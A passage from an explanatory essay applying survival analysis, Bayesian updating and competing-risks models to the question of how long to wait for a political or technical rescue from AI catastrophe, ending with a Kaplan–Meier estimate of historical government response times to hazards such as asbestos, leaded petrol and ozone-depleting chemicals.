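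A person can have both kinds of doubt at once. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the rescue will never come, and otherwise hold the vague gamma prior. Their probability that it will never come rises to 33% after ten years without a rescue and reaches 50% only after thirty. It rises slowly because a long wait is almost as likely if the rescue is very slow as if it is impossible. The formula also assumes that whether the rescue is possible was settled at the start. If an election or an accident could make an impossible treaty possible, the chance of ever getting one falls more slowly than q(t).

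Doctors use the same arithmetic for cancer patients. In a cure model, a treatment cures some patients permanently and the rest relapse at some rate. Suppose a patient's treatment had a 50% chance of working, and the patient would relapse at a rate of 20% a year if it failed. After five years without a relapse, there is a 73% chance that it worked. This is the probability of "never" from the treaty example, except that here "never" means the patient is cured.

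Doctors have an advantage over people waiting for a rescue, because they can follow hundreds of patients. If relapses almost stop after some years while many patients are still well, the share still well is a fair estimate of the share cured. Somebody waiting for an AI treaty has only one case to watch, and however long they wait without a treaty, that case alone can't show whether one will never come or is just very slow to come. To tell the difference, they need either a prior or a record of comparable cases.

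### How long to keep trying

Economists have derived the same falling curve for people who must decide how long to pursue something that may not work. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, imagine several players who divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one. If the risky option is good, successes come at random at some rate. If it is bad, none ever come. It might be a new drug or an unexplored oil field. The first success proves that the option is good. Until then, the probability p that it is good changes over each short stretch of time dt by

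dp = −K × λ × p(1 − p) dt,

where K is the total effort that the players put into the risky option and λ is the rate of success per unit of effort.

When K is 1, this gives the q(t) above. When five teams are working, K is 5, and one year without success lowers a 50% chance to 27%. When nobody is working on the risky option, K is 0 and p does not change. So a year in which nobody negotiated is no evidence about whether negotiations could succeed, though it may be evidence about whether anyone will ever negotiate.

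The model also gives a point at which to stop. Suppose a lone player starts with a 50% chance that the risky option is good and discounts the future at 5% a year. A good risky option pays three times as much as the safe one and produces successes at a rate of 20% a year. A player who cared only about the immediate payoff would quit after 3.5 years without success, when the chance that the option is good had fallen to a third. One who also values what a success would make possible would continue for 11.5 years, until the chance had fallen to 9%. Quitting then can still be a mistake, since one good option in ten would have produced nothing by that point.

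Groups may quit earlier than they should. Five players who cooperated fully would continue until the chance had fallen to 2.3%. If each decides independently and they all behave alike, they stop at 9%, like the lone player, because each would rather let the others do the trying. AI labs that publish their safety research are in a similar position because each can benefit from what the others find. They might abandon a promising approach too early even if everyone had updated correctly.

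Keller and colleagues' players can put a single number on their chances. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies someone who has only a range of probabilities and judges each choice by the worst case within it. Suppose a project that can work would succeed at a rate of 20% a year, and its costs make it sensible to stop once the chance that it can work falls to 20%. Someone who starts at 50% stops after about seven years. For someone with a range of 30% to 70%, the lower end reaches 20% after less than three years and the upper end after about eleven. By then the worst case is giving up on something that would have worked, so this person goes by the upper end and carries on much longer. If they foresee this, they may quit very early to prevent it.

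The range does not narrow over time, at least when measured in odds. Every quiet year multiplies the odds at both ends by the same number, so the upper odds are always 5.4 times the lower. The same is true of two people who start at 30% and 70%. Both become more pessimistic about the rescue, but quiet years alone will never settle their disagreement.

### When no news is good news

So far, only good news could arrive, but some hopes can also end suddenly, as when a researcher proves that a safety technique cannot work or a government rules out a treaty for good. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models both kinds of news. Conclusive good news arrives at one rate if a project is good, and conclusive bad news at another if it is bad. Silence is evidence against the project if good news would have come faster, and evidence for it if bad news would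 have.

Suppose that talks between two AI rivals have a 50% chance of being serious. Serious talks produce a treaty at 20% a year, and hopeless ones collapse at 5% a year. If five years pass with neither, the chance that the talks are serious falls to 32%. If both rates are 20%, the chance stays at 50%. If serious talks produce a treaty at only 5% a year but hopeless ones collapse at 20%, it rises to 68%. Five years without a treaty is therefore weaker evidence that the talks are hopeless if hopeless talks would probably have collapsed by now.

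Silence can also be encouraging when the better outcome takes longer. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, considers a worker who does not know how valuable an unfinished task will be. If valuable tasks take longer on average, the worker grows more hopeful as the task goes on. A treaty with inspections probably takes longer to negotiate than a joint statement of concern. Suppose diplomats are equally likely to be working on either, and would finish the treaty at a rate of 10% a year and the statement at 30%. After three years without a result, there is a 65% chance that they are working on the treaty.

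Sometimes the only news that can arrive is bad. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) models a firm deciding when to invest, where the only public news about its prospects is of breakdowns. Suppose there are five periods, each with a 10% chance of a breakdown. The chance of getting through all five without one is 59% at the start, 66% after one quiet period, 81% after three, and 100% after the fifth. An AI treaty already in force would be similar, since the news to fear is that somebody has broken it.

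### Responses that take years to build

A constant rate means that a rescue is as likely in the first month as in any later one. That is implausible for many rescues. A government that wants to regulate AI must draft a law, pass it, and hire people who understand the technology. The Weibull distribution, which the textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* surveys alongside the constant rate, can describe a rate that changes over time. The probability of t quiet years is

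e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s is the scale, in years, and k is the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant rate. Above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, and below 1 it falls.

With a shape of 3 and a scale of 15 years, the hazard rate is zero at the start, 2.2% a year after five years, 8.9% after ten and 20% after fifteen. The average wait is 13.4 years, close to the 15 years that a constant rate of 1 in 15 would give. But the chance of five years without a rescue is 96% under the rising rate and only 72% under the constant rate. If two people each start with a 50% probability that rescue will never come, five years without one raise it to 51% for the person who otherwise expects the rising rate and 58% for the person who otherwise expects the constant rate.

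This makes the build-up convenient for an optimist, since it explains nearly all of the early silence. But twenty quiet years have only a 9% chance under the build-up, compared with 26% under the constant rate. By then the first person's chance of ever seeing the rescue has dropped from 50% to 9%, and the second's to 21%. An optimist who cites the build-up in year five and switches to a constant rate by year twenty is avoiding the evidence both times.

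It is also harder to know when to give up on something that yields nothing for years. Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends*, compare a steady option that pays 1 a year with an ambitious one that pays nothing until some unknown date, after which its yearly payoff grows by α every year. For somebody with T years in total, the plan that best limits regret, whatever that date turns out to be, is to try the ambitious option for

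T − √(2T/α)

years and then switch if it has still paid nothing. With 40 years and α = 0.2, that means trying for 20 years. With α = 0.8, it means trying for 30. The person can set the date in advance, because silence before the payoff begins gives them no reason to change it. A research funder could do the same with a slow approach to AI safety, and would be less tempted to quit after every disappointing year.

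### Can a rescue be overdue?

This table shows how six different beliefs about a rescue should change after five years without one. The expected rate is the average of the rates the person still thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities.

| Belief at the start | Chance of five quiet years | Expected yearly rate, before and after | Chance that it ever comes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
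| The rate is known to be 10% | 61% | 10%, then 10% | 100%, then 100% |
| The rate is about 10%, firmly held | 61% | 10%, then 9.5% | 100%, then 100% |
| The rate is about 10%, vaguely held | 67% | 10%, then 6.7% | 100%, then 100% |
| It may be impossible (50%); otherwise the rate is 20% | 68% | 10%, then 5.4% | 50%, then 27% |
| It will build up over about 15 years | 96% | 0%, then 2.2% | 100%, then 100% |
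| It may be impossible (20%); otherwise it will build up over about 15 years | 97% | 0%, then 1.8% | 80%, then 79% |

People who call a rescue overdue usually mean that the long wait has made it more likely to come soon. Only the two beliefs that involve a build-up support this. On the first belief, the wait changes nothing, and on the other three it makes a rescue soon less likely. It's reasonable to be surprised that no rescue has come, but surprise is often a reason to think one's original estimate of the rate was too high.

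The remaining wait can get shorter or longer as quiet years pass. With the build-up, the average remaining wait falls from 13.4 years at the start to 8.8 after five quiet years and 3.5 after fifteen. With the vague gamma prior, the median remaining wait grows from 10 years to 15 and then 25 over the same period. Sornette and Knopoff found that the expected wait eventually shrinks if very long gaps are rarer than a constant rate would make them, and eventually grows if they are more common. They also found that the direction can reverse depending on whether gaps have a maximum length, which no finite record can establish.

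Geology has examples of both kinds. Michael Poland, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, explains that stress on a fault builds up at a fairly steady rate, so large earthquakes can be fairly regular. The Yellowstone volcano, however, gets its magma in irregular batches. Dozens of lava flows there came in tight clusters up to hundreds of thousands of years apart. Yellowstone has had only three huge eruptions, and Poland considers an average of the two gaps between them meaningless, so it can't support the common claim that another is overdue.

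Some of what an AI rescue needs builds up over time, including draft laws, trained inspectors and published research. Political attention may instead surge after an alarming event and then fade. Anyone who says that a political rescue is overdue should be able to point to something that has kept growing while no rescue came.

Forecasters can be too sure of the schedule even for earthquakes on a single fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985, the seismologists Bakun and Lindh forecast another within five years of 1988. The next one came in 2004. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), explains that the forecast window was so narrow because Bakun and Lindh had treated the 1934 earthquake as early, set off by a smaller shock nearby. By later methods, which allow for more irregular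 gaps, the 2004 earthquake was not late. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue more harshly that it also differed in character from the one predicted, and that a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect it anyway. Bakun and Lindh had six past earthquakes to work from, far more evidence than anyone has for forecasting an AI treaty.

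An overdue rescue can also become less likely as the wait goes on. Vaupel and Yashin show that if most of a group faces a steadily rising rate and the rest are immune, the rate for the whole group rises and then falls, as divorce rates do over the length of a marriage. The expected rate under the last belief in the table follows the same pattern. It climbs to about 12% a year after 16 or 17 quiet years, because the build-up is far advanced by then. After that, the growing suspicion that the rescue is impossible outweighs the build-up. By year 25 the expected rate is about 2%, and the chance that the rescue will ever come has fallen to 4%.

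## From a missing rescue to the probability of catastrophe

A rescue can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes first. A treaty signed in 2040, for example, can't help people whom AI killed in 2035. A catastrophe estimate therefore has to account for when a rescue might happen, as well as how likely it is. The simplest model gives the rescue a hazard rate of r and the catastrophe a hazard rate of c, and whichever happens first decides the outcome.

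Medical statisticians call this competing risks. *Competing risks and the clinical community* summarises the standard picture, in which a patient starts in one state and can leave it in two ways. Each exit has its own hazard rate, and taking one rules out the other. Both exits are usually bad for the patient, whereas here one of them, the rescue, is good.

In any short stretch of time, the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to c and the chance of a rescue to r. So if one of them happens in that stretch, it is the catastrophe with probability

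c / (c + r).

If both rates are constant, the probability that the catastrophe comes before the rescue is always the catastrophe's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the catastrophe has a rate of 5% a year and the rescue 10%, that probability is one third. There is a 47% chance that neither happens in the next five years, and if neither does, the probability is still one third. Somebody who knows both rates and faces no deadline has no reason to become more pessimistic because the rescue hasn't come.

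The probability of catastrophe by a given date depends on the rate of rescue as well as the rate of catastrophe. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains the same point for causes of death: the chance of dying from one cause by a given date depends on the rates of all the others. A 5% yearly rate of catastrophe means a 39% chance of one within ten years if no rescue is possible, but 26% if rescue has a yearly rate of 10%. If faster AI progress doubled both rates, one or the other would happen sooner, but the chance that catastrophe comes first would stay at one third. If it doubled only the catastrophe's rate, that chance would rise to one half.

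### Time lost and rate learned

Many people who worry about AI do have a deadline in mind, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose catastrophe will strike in exactly ten years unless a rescue comes first. Suppose also that the rescue's rate has the vague gamma prior from before, with a = 1 and b = 10, so the expected rate is 10% a year. The chance of no rescue in the next T years is b/(b + T). Over ten years that is 10/20, so the catastrophe estimate starts at 50%.

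Now five years pass without a rescue, and five remain. If the person had learned nothing about the rate, the chance of no rescue in the remaining years would be 10/15, or 67%. But five years without a rescue raise their b to 15 and lower the expected rate to 6.7%, so the chance is 15/20, or 75%. Of the 25 points by which the estimate rose, about 17 came from lost time and 8 from what the person learned about the rate.

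We can check this with the averaging rule. At the start, there was a two-thirds chance of five quiet years, which would raise the estimate to 75%, and a one-third chance of a rescue, which would lower it to zero. Two thirds of 75% is 50%, the starting estimate.

The split between the two effects depends on what the person believed. This table applies the same deadline to four beliefs from the previous section.

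| Belief about the rescue | Estimate with ten years left | With five years left, belief unchanged | With five years left, belief updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is certainly 10% | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| The rate is about 10%, firmly held | 39% | 61% | 63% |
| The rate is about 10%, vaguely held | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| It may be impossible (50%); otherwise the rate is 20% | 57% | 68% | 83% |

For the first two people, nearly all of the rise comes from the passage of time. For the last person, more than half comes from the growing suspicion that no rescue is possible. So two people can agree that things look worse than five years ago and still disagree about whether governments have proved slow.

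By contrast, when a rescue takes years to build up, its absence in the early years raises the estimate only slightly, because it was unlikely to come that soon. With the rising rate described earlier, which gives an average wait of 13.4 years, the estimate starts at 74% and reaches 77% after five years without a rescue.

Few people think catastrophe is certain if the deadline passes without a rescue. If someone puts the chance at 40%, and a rescue would remove the danger entirely, every figure in the table is multiplied by 0.4. On the vague prior, their estimate starts at 20% and rises to 30% after five years without a rescue, and further years without one can't raise it above 40%.

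Lost time matters only if the deadline stays fixed. Some people have thought for years that superintelligence is about ten years away. If five years pass without a rescue and the deadline is still ten years off, the estimate on the vague prior is 15/25, or 60%. The whole rise from 50% comes from the lower estimated rate of rescue, because there is as much time left as before.

### The catastrophe has not happened either

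There is a good argument that a quiet period should not change the estimate at all. In the years when nobody rescued us from AI, AI did not kill us either. So it seems that a person who lowers their expected rate of rescue because none has come should also lower their expected rate of catastrophe.

With gamma priors the argument can be made exact. Let the catastrophe's rate have settings a₁ and b, and let the rescue's rate have settings a₂ and the same b. The probability that the catastrophe comes first is then

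a₁ / (a₁ + a₂),

and b does not appear in it. Five years with neither event change b to b + 5 in both priors and leave a₁ and a₂ alone, so the estimate stays exactly where it was. If both priors are the vague one, it is 50% at the start, 50% after five years and 50% after fifty.

Someone who waits an hour at a stop served by two bus lines and sees no bus learns that buses are rare on that road, but not which line runs more often. Likewise, when neither event happens, that is evidence about the sum of their rates, not the ratio. It also changes the expected timing. With two vague priors, there is initially an even chance that at least one of the events will happen within 4.1 years. After five years with neither, that becomes 6.2 years.

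The result depends on both priors having the same b. If they differ, years with neither event count more heavily against whichever event the person knew less about. Suppose the catastrophe's prior is worth 50 years of observation, with an expected rate of 2% a year, and the rescue's is worth ten, with an expected rate of 10%. The catastrophe estimate starts at 25% and rises to 29% after five such years and 36% after twenty. If the priors are swapped, it falls from 75% to 71% and then 64%.

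Doubt about whether an event can happen at all has a larger effect. Suppose the catastrophe has a known rate of 10% a year, while the rescue has a 50% chance of being impossible and otherwise a rate of 20% a year. Five quiet years, in which neither happens, raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 67% to 82%. If the two are swapped, so that the catastrophe is the one that may be impossible, five quiet years lower the estimate from 33% to 18%. Many disagreements about AI are probably between people who doubt that governments can act and people who doubt that AI can take over, and the same quiet years make both groups more confident.

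### When past safety says little

The symmetry fails most badly if the danger is new. No AI system of 2015 could have taken control of anything important, however bad its design. Surviving 2015 is therefore no evidence that the systems of 2027 will be safe, just as a clean driving record is no evidence of good driving in someone who has never driven.

Suppose both rates have the vague prior, but a catastrophe is impossible for the first five years. The estimate starts at 38% because the rescue has a head start. If five years pass without a rescue, the loss of that head start alone raises the estimate to 50%. The person has also learned that rescues are slower than they had thought, but nothing about catastrophes, which raises the estimate further to 57%.

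The danger probably grows gradually, so past years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of future safety. If the hazard rate doubled every year, next year would be more dangerous than all the previous years combined.

An optimist can fairly reply that the chance of rescue also grows with capability. Much then depends on whether rescue or catastrophe became possible first. Suppose we again count the wait for a rescue from late 2022, but AI has only just become capable of catastrophe. Then about four years without either event are evidence against a rescue, and almost none of that time is evidence against a catastrophe. If both became possible at about the same time, the symmetry argument mostly holds again.

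### Evidence that only survivors can have

Another reason to doubt that past safety is good evidence is that nobody can observe a world in which they died. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because even if they were frequent, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped. If this is right, only the absence of rescue is evidence, and the absence of catastrophe should not change our estimate. With vague priors for both, five years with neither event would then raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 50% to 57% instead of leaving it unchanged.

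*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads people to systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Only one in eleven of the periods that humanity survives would contain an eruption. Survivors who estimated the eruption rate from the geological record would therefore seem to underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

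Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. If eruptions came every other period, humanity's chance of lasting twenty periods would be about 1 in 156,000, compared with 18% if they came once in eleven periods. Humanity's long survival is therefore strong evidence for a low rate. This evidence exactly cancels the supposed bias, so the rate in the record is the right estimate.

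Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence, and a human who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise. The argument relies on a disputed view of how to reason about chance when the outcome affects how many people exist. But anyone who discards survival as evidence would have to accept the odd conclusion that a thousand safe years are no more reassuring than one.

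The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's late formation to estimate that natural sterilising events happen at most about once in a billion years. They add that this limit does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible. For those, the stronger reason to discount past safety is that the technology did not yet exist.

### More than one rescue

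If several rescues are independent and any one of them would be enough, their hazard rates add. Regulation at 5% a year, a technical solution at 3% and a treaty at 2% total 10% a year. With a catastrophe rate of 5% a year, the estimated probability of catastrophe is one third, as before. Losing only the treaty would raise it to 38%, and losing only regulation would raise it to 50%.

Adding the rates of two rescues overstates the chance of rescue when one event could bring both. Suppose an alarming accident would lead to both regulation and a treaty, and such accidents have a rate of 3% a year. Suppose also that other causes bring regulation at a rate of 2% a year and a treaty at the same rate. Regulation and a treaty then each have a rate of 5%, but the rate at which at least one arrives is 7%, not 10%. Over ten years, the chance of no rescue is 50%, whereas adding the rates would give 37%.

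Rescues can also share a lasting cause, such as competent institutions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world's institutions are competent, and that regulation, a treaty and a technical solution each have a rate of 6% a year if they are and 1% if they are not. After five years without regulation, the chance that institutions are competent falls to 44%, and the expected rate of a treaty falls from 3.5% to 3.2%, even for somebody who has heard no news about treaties. If none of the three has arrived in those five years, the chance of competence falls to 32% and the expected rate of a treaty to 2.6%.

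This works in the other direction too. If regulation came right away but was too weak to be a rescue on its own, the chance of competence would rise to 86% and the expected rate of a treaty to 5.3%. A partial success can matter more as evidence about what else is coming than for its direct effects, unless governments would treat a weak law as an excuse to skip the treaty.

How much people learn when no rescue comes also depends on whether the same uncertainty affects every rescue. Suppose there are three possible rescues, each with an unknown rate expected to be 3.3% a year, and learning about one reveals nothing about the others. With a ten-year deadline, the estimated probability of catastrophe starts at 42% and rises to 67% after five years without a rescue. If the three share one unknown rate, with the same expected total, the figures are 50% and 75%. Errors in three independent estimates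 partly cancel, so a person with several unrelated grounds for hope should start out less worried than one whose hopes all depend on the same governments.

Even Akash's list of nineteen rescues left out government action, so the estimate should allow for rescues that nobody has listed. Suppose the listed rescues have a combined rate of 7% a year and unlisted rescues have a rate of 3%. With ten years to go, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 37%. If news then ruled out every listed rescue, the estimate should rise only to 74%, because an unlisted one could still happen.

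Unlike such news, silence also counts against the unlisted rescues, because they have failed to arrive too. Their probability may even fall more, since people usually know less about the rate of something they have not thought of, and an uncertain estimate falls faster. If the 7% for listed rescues rests on the equivalent of 100 years of observation and the 3% for unlisted ones on only ten, ten quiet years lower the 7% to 6.4% and the 3% to 1.5%. The case for keeping more hope is that new kinds of rescue become possible as AI changes. In 2016, for example, no AI system could have done most of the safety research itself.

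### When the deadline moves

These calculations all took the deadline as given, but forecasts of when AI will become most dangerous moved a great deal in 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, a loss of well over a year in a single quarter. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

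The largest change came on 10 November and concerned what the group calls a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone in the group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down a lot. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

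Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%.

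To compare the effect of an earlier deadline with that of silence, we can move the deadline for a rescue from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2027. With the vague prior, and assuming that catastrophe is certain without a rescue, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 81% in mid-August. Nearly three quiet months raise it to 83%, and learning about the rate accounts for only about a third of a point of that increase. The new deadline then raises it to 94%. If the chance of catastrophe without a rescue by the deadline is instead 40%, the three figures are 32%, 33% and 38%. In both cases, the earlier deadline raises the estimate several times as much as the silence does.

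These numbers rest on the simplifying assumption that the deadline is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. The real deadline is the point of no return, after which human decisions can in practice no longer change the outcome, and the two may not coincide. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

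Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are bringing forward their predicted dates for superintelligence too quickly. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. But people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that outdoes experts in every field, because it may require data from outside AI research. METR's estimate isn't evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the speed-up. Someone who accepts both points might reasonably bring their predicted date forward by months rather than years.

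The deadline here is how long we would have if no rescue came. A deliberate slowdown is one of the rescues people hope for, so the right forecast to use is one that assumes no slowdown. A forecast that allows for slowdowns will give later dates. If you used one of those dates as the deadline and then added a chance of a slowdown, you would count the same rescue twice.

A closer deadline might also provoke a rescue. Lifland and colleagues responded to their new forecast by calling for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development. But a higher rate of rescue helps little when hardly any time is left. If alarm doubled the expected rate, the 94% in the example would fall only to 89%.

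### Slow rises and sharp falls

The person described earlier, who has a ten-year deadline and thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if no rescue comes, starts with an overall estimate of 20%. In the first year there is a 91% chance that no rescue will come and the estimate will rise to 22%, and a 9% chance that one will come and the estimate will drop to zero. Each further year without a rescue adds another 2 points. At the outset, the chance of nine rises in a row is 53%. Anyone who saw nine years of rising estimates might well conclude that this person was failing to anticipate the evidence they would see, even though they had done nothing wrong.

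Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating seems to count against them. He argues that evidence generally moves people towards the truth, so those who think a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried. Steadily growing worry is then a warning sign. But he allows exceptions. One, again from Katja Grace, is a long drive planned for 3 p.m. that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. As 3 p.m. approaches and the trip is still on, the chance of an accident that day rises slightly. During the drive it falls again, because less of the road remains.

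Waiting for a rescue works the same way. The person at 20% expects to be more worried for as long as no rescue comes, but they have an 80% chance of ending up not worried at all. There is a 50% chance that a rescue arrives, and a 30% chance that the deadline passes with neither a rescue nor a catastrophe. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is right about where they will probably end up, but wrong about the years before that.

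His limits on the size of the change still apply. However long this person waits without a rescue, the wait alone can't take their estimate past the 40% they gave to catastrophe without one. If they are at 60% in year eight, something else must have persuaded them, and they should be able to name it. They should also be ready to lower their estimate as far as their earlier numbers implied if a real rescue comes. If they drop only from 36% to 30%, either the news was worse than it looked or their earlier increases were too large. Carlsmith recalls a conversation in which somebody worried about AI would let observations increase their concern but would accept only theoretical arguments for reducing it. A person with that attitude would raise their estimate slowly while no rescue came, but would never lower it sharply when one did.

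A sharp rise can also be sound if the news was unlikely. Under Kokotajlo's model, METR's finding had a less than 4% chance, low enough to allow a very large update. Mowshowitz suspects that this probability was too low. The companies had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he thinks many people were only now making updates they should have made earlier. On that view, the November jump corrected an old error rather than reflecting new evidence.

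Forecasting errors that all lean one way give Mowshowitz some support. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. Only company leaders had mostly expected too much, and their overestimates were slight. This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasters suggests, because they were all predicting the same 18 months, and one unexpectedly fast stretch would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction.

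A belief that keeps swinging is harder to defend than one that creeps upwards. Suppose someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 30% whenever an AI summit fails, and falls back to 20% whenever a new one is announced. By the averaging rule, the rise can have at most a two in three chance, and the fall at most seven in eight. The chance of ten such rises and falls in a row should therefore be less than 0.5%. Carlsmith mentions a possible explanation from Grace, that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they have been thinking about. If so, the person would do better to average their recent estimates than to trust today's.

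## How long governments have taken to respond to dangerous technologies

The examples so far gave treaties and laws a hazard rate of about 10% a year, mainly because 10% is easy to calculate with. Historians have dated the warnings governments received about other dangerous technologies, and the responses to them. We can use the waits between the two to estimate a less arbitrary, though still rough, rate for political rescues, much as forecasters use the gaps between past earthquakes.

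The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. In the first volume (2001), specialists traced 14 hazards from the first warning to the authorities' response. The second (2013) added leaded petrol, mercury and many others. Some of the cases below come from these volumes, and the rest rely on other histories and on well-known reports and treaties.

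### Eleven cases

In the table, the first credible warning is the first time somebody with relevant knowledge put the danger on record. A binding measure is a rule people had to obey, so voluntary agreements don't count. An adequate measure ended the practice or removed most of the danger, which makes it the closest match to a rescue. Adequacy and expert consensus are matters of judgement, and another author would move some of these dates by several years.

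| Danger, and where | First use | First credible warning | Expert consensus | First binding measure | Adequate measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, UK | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | 1999 |
| Lead paint, US | antiquity | 1914 | 1925 | 1971 | 1978 |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1923 | 1922 | 1977 | 1973 | 1995 |
| Vinyl chloride, US | about 1930 | 1930 | 1974 | 1974 | 1974 |
| Smog, Los Angeles | 1908 | 1943 | 1952 | 1948 | 1970 |
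| Nuclear weapons, world | 1945 | 1945 | 1945 | 1963 | none yet |
| Climate change, world | 1712 | 1965 | 1995 | 1997 | none yet |
| Antibiotics in animal feed, UK | about 1950 | 1969 | after 2001 | 1971 | 2006 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1972 | 1973 | never | 1976 | 1976 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, world | 1930 | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 | 1992 |
| Space debris, world | 1957 | 1978 | 1999 | none yet | none yet |

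The response to asbestos took the longest. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government study in 1930 found that 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had the lung disease asbestosis. Dust rules introduced in 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The UK banned asbestos completely in 1999.

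The dates for leaded petrol, and most of those for lead paint, come from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* dates the early warnings about vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, from 1930 to 1961. It dates governments' swift response to 1974, the year rare liver cancers among PVC workers became public.

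In June 1945, scientists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that using the atomic bomb would start an arms race. The first treaty to restrict the weapons broadly, the partial test ban, came 18 years later, in 1963. Rules for work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, took three years. Researchers in the field raised the alarm about their own work in 1973, paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. In 1976 their main funder, the US National Institutes of Health, issued rules for the laboratories it supported. Later experience suggested that the danger was smaller than the researchers had feared.

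Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and the Kyoto Protocol set the first binding limits on emissions in 1997. The UK restricted some antibiotics in animal feed in 1971, two years after an official report, but others could still be used to make animals grow faster until the EU banned the practice in 2006. In 1978, the US scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described how collisions between satellites could produce a belt of debris, and no treaty yet requires anyone to limit debris.

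### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Three of the eleven cases still have no adequate measure. These cases are censored, meaning that we know only the minimum length of the wait. The median wait from the first warning is about 40 years if we leave them out and 48 if we treat them as having ended in 2026. Both figures are too low, because the first excludes some of the longest waits and the second counts only the years up to 2026.

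Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. Their method sorts the cases by length of wait. Each time a case ends in a response, the method multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not end then. A censored case counts among the remaining cases until the point where its observation stops, then drops out without lowering the share.

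| Years since the warning | Cases remaining | What happens | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | Recombinant DNA ends | 91% |
| 18 | 10 | Ozone-depleting chemicals end | 82% |
| 27 | 9 | Los Angeles smog ends | 73% |
| 37 | 8 | Antibiotics in feed end | 64% |
| 44 | 7 | Vinyl chloride ends | 55% |
| 48 | 6 | Space debris drops out | 55% |
| 61 | 5 | Climate change drops out | 55% |
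| 64 | 4 | Lead paint ends | 41% |
| 73 | 3 | Leaded petrol ends | 27% |
| 81 | 2 | Nuclear weapons drop out | 27% |
| 101 | 1 | Asbestos ends | 0% |

At 64 years, for example, four cases remain and one ends, so the share still waiting falls by a quarter, from 55% to 41%. The median is therefore 64 years, the first point at which no more than half are still waiting. The share reaches 0% at the end only because the longest wait in the table is one that ended. For first binding measures, the same method gives a median of 32 years.

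The method assumes that the censored cases had the same prospects as the others that had waited equally long. That is doubtful here, because responding to nuclear weapons, climate change and space debris requires rival countries to agree. Of the four such cases in the table, only the wait for action on ozone-depleting chemicals has ended, so this group has no median. If a rescue from AI requires a treaty between rivals, the wait will probably be longer than the full table suggests.

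### Where the clock starts

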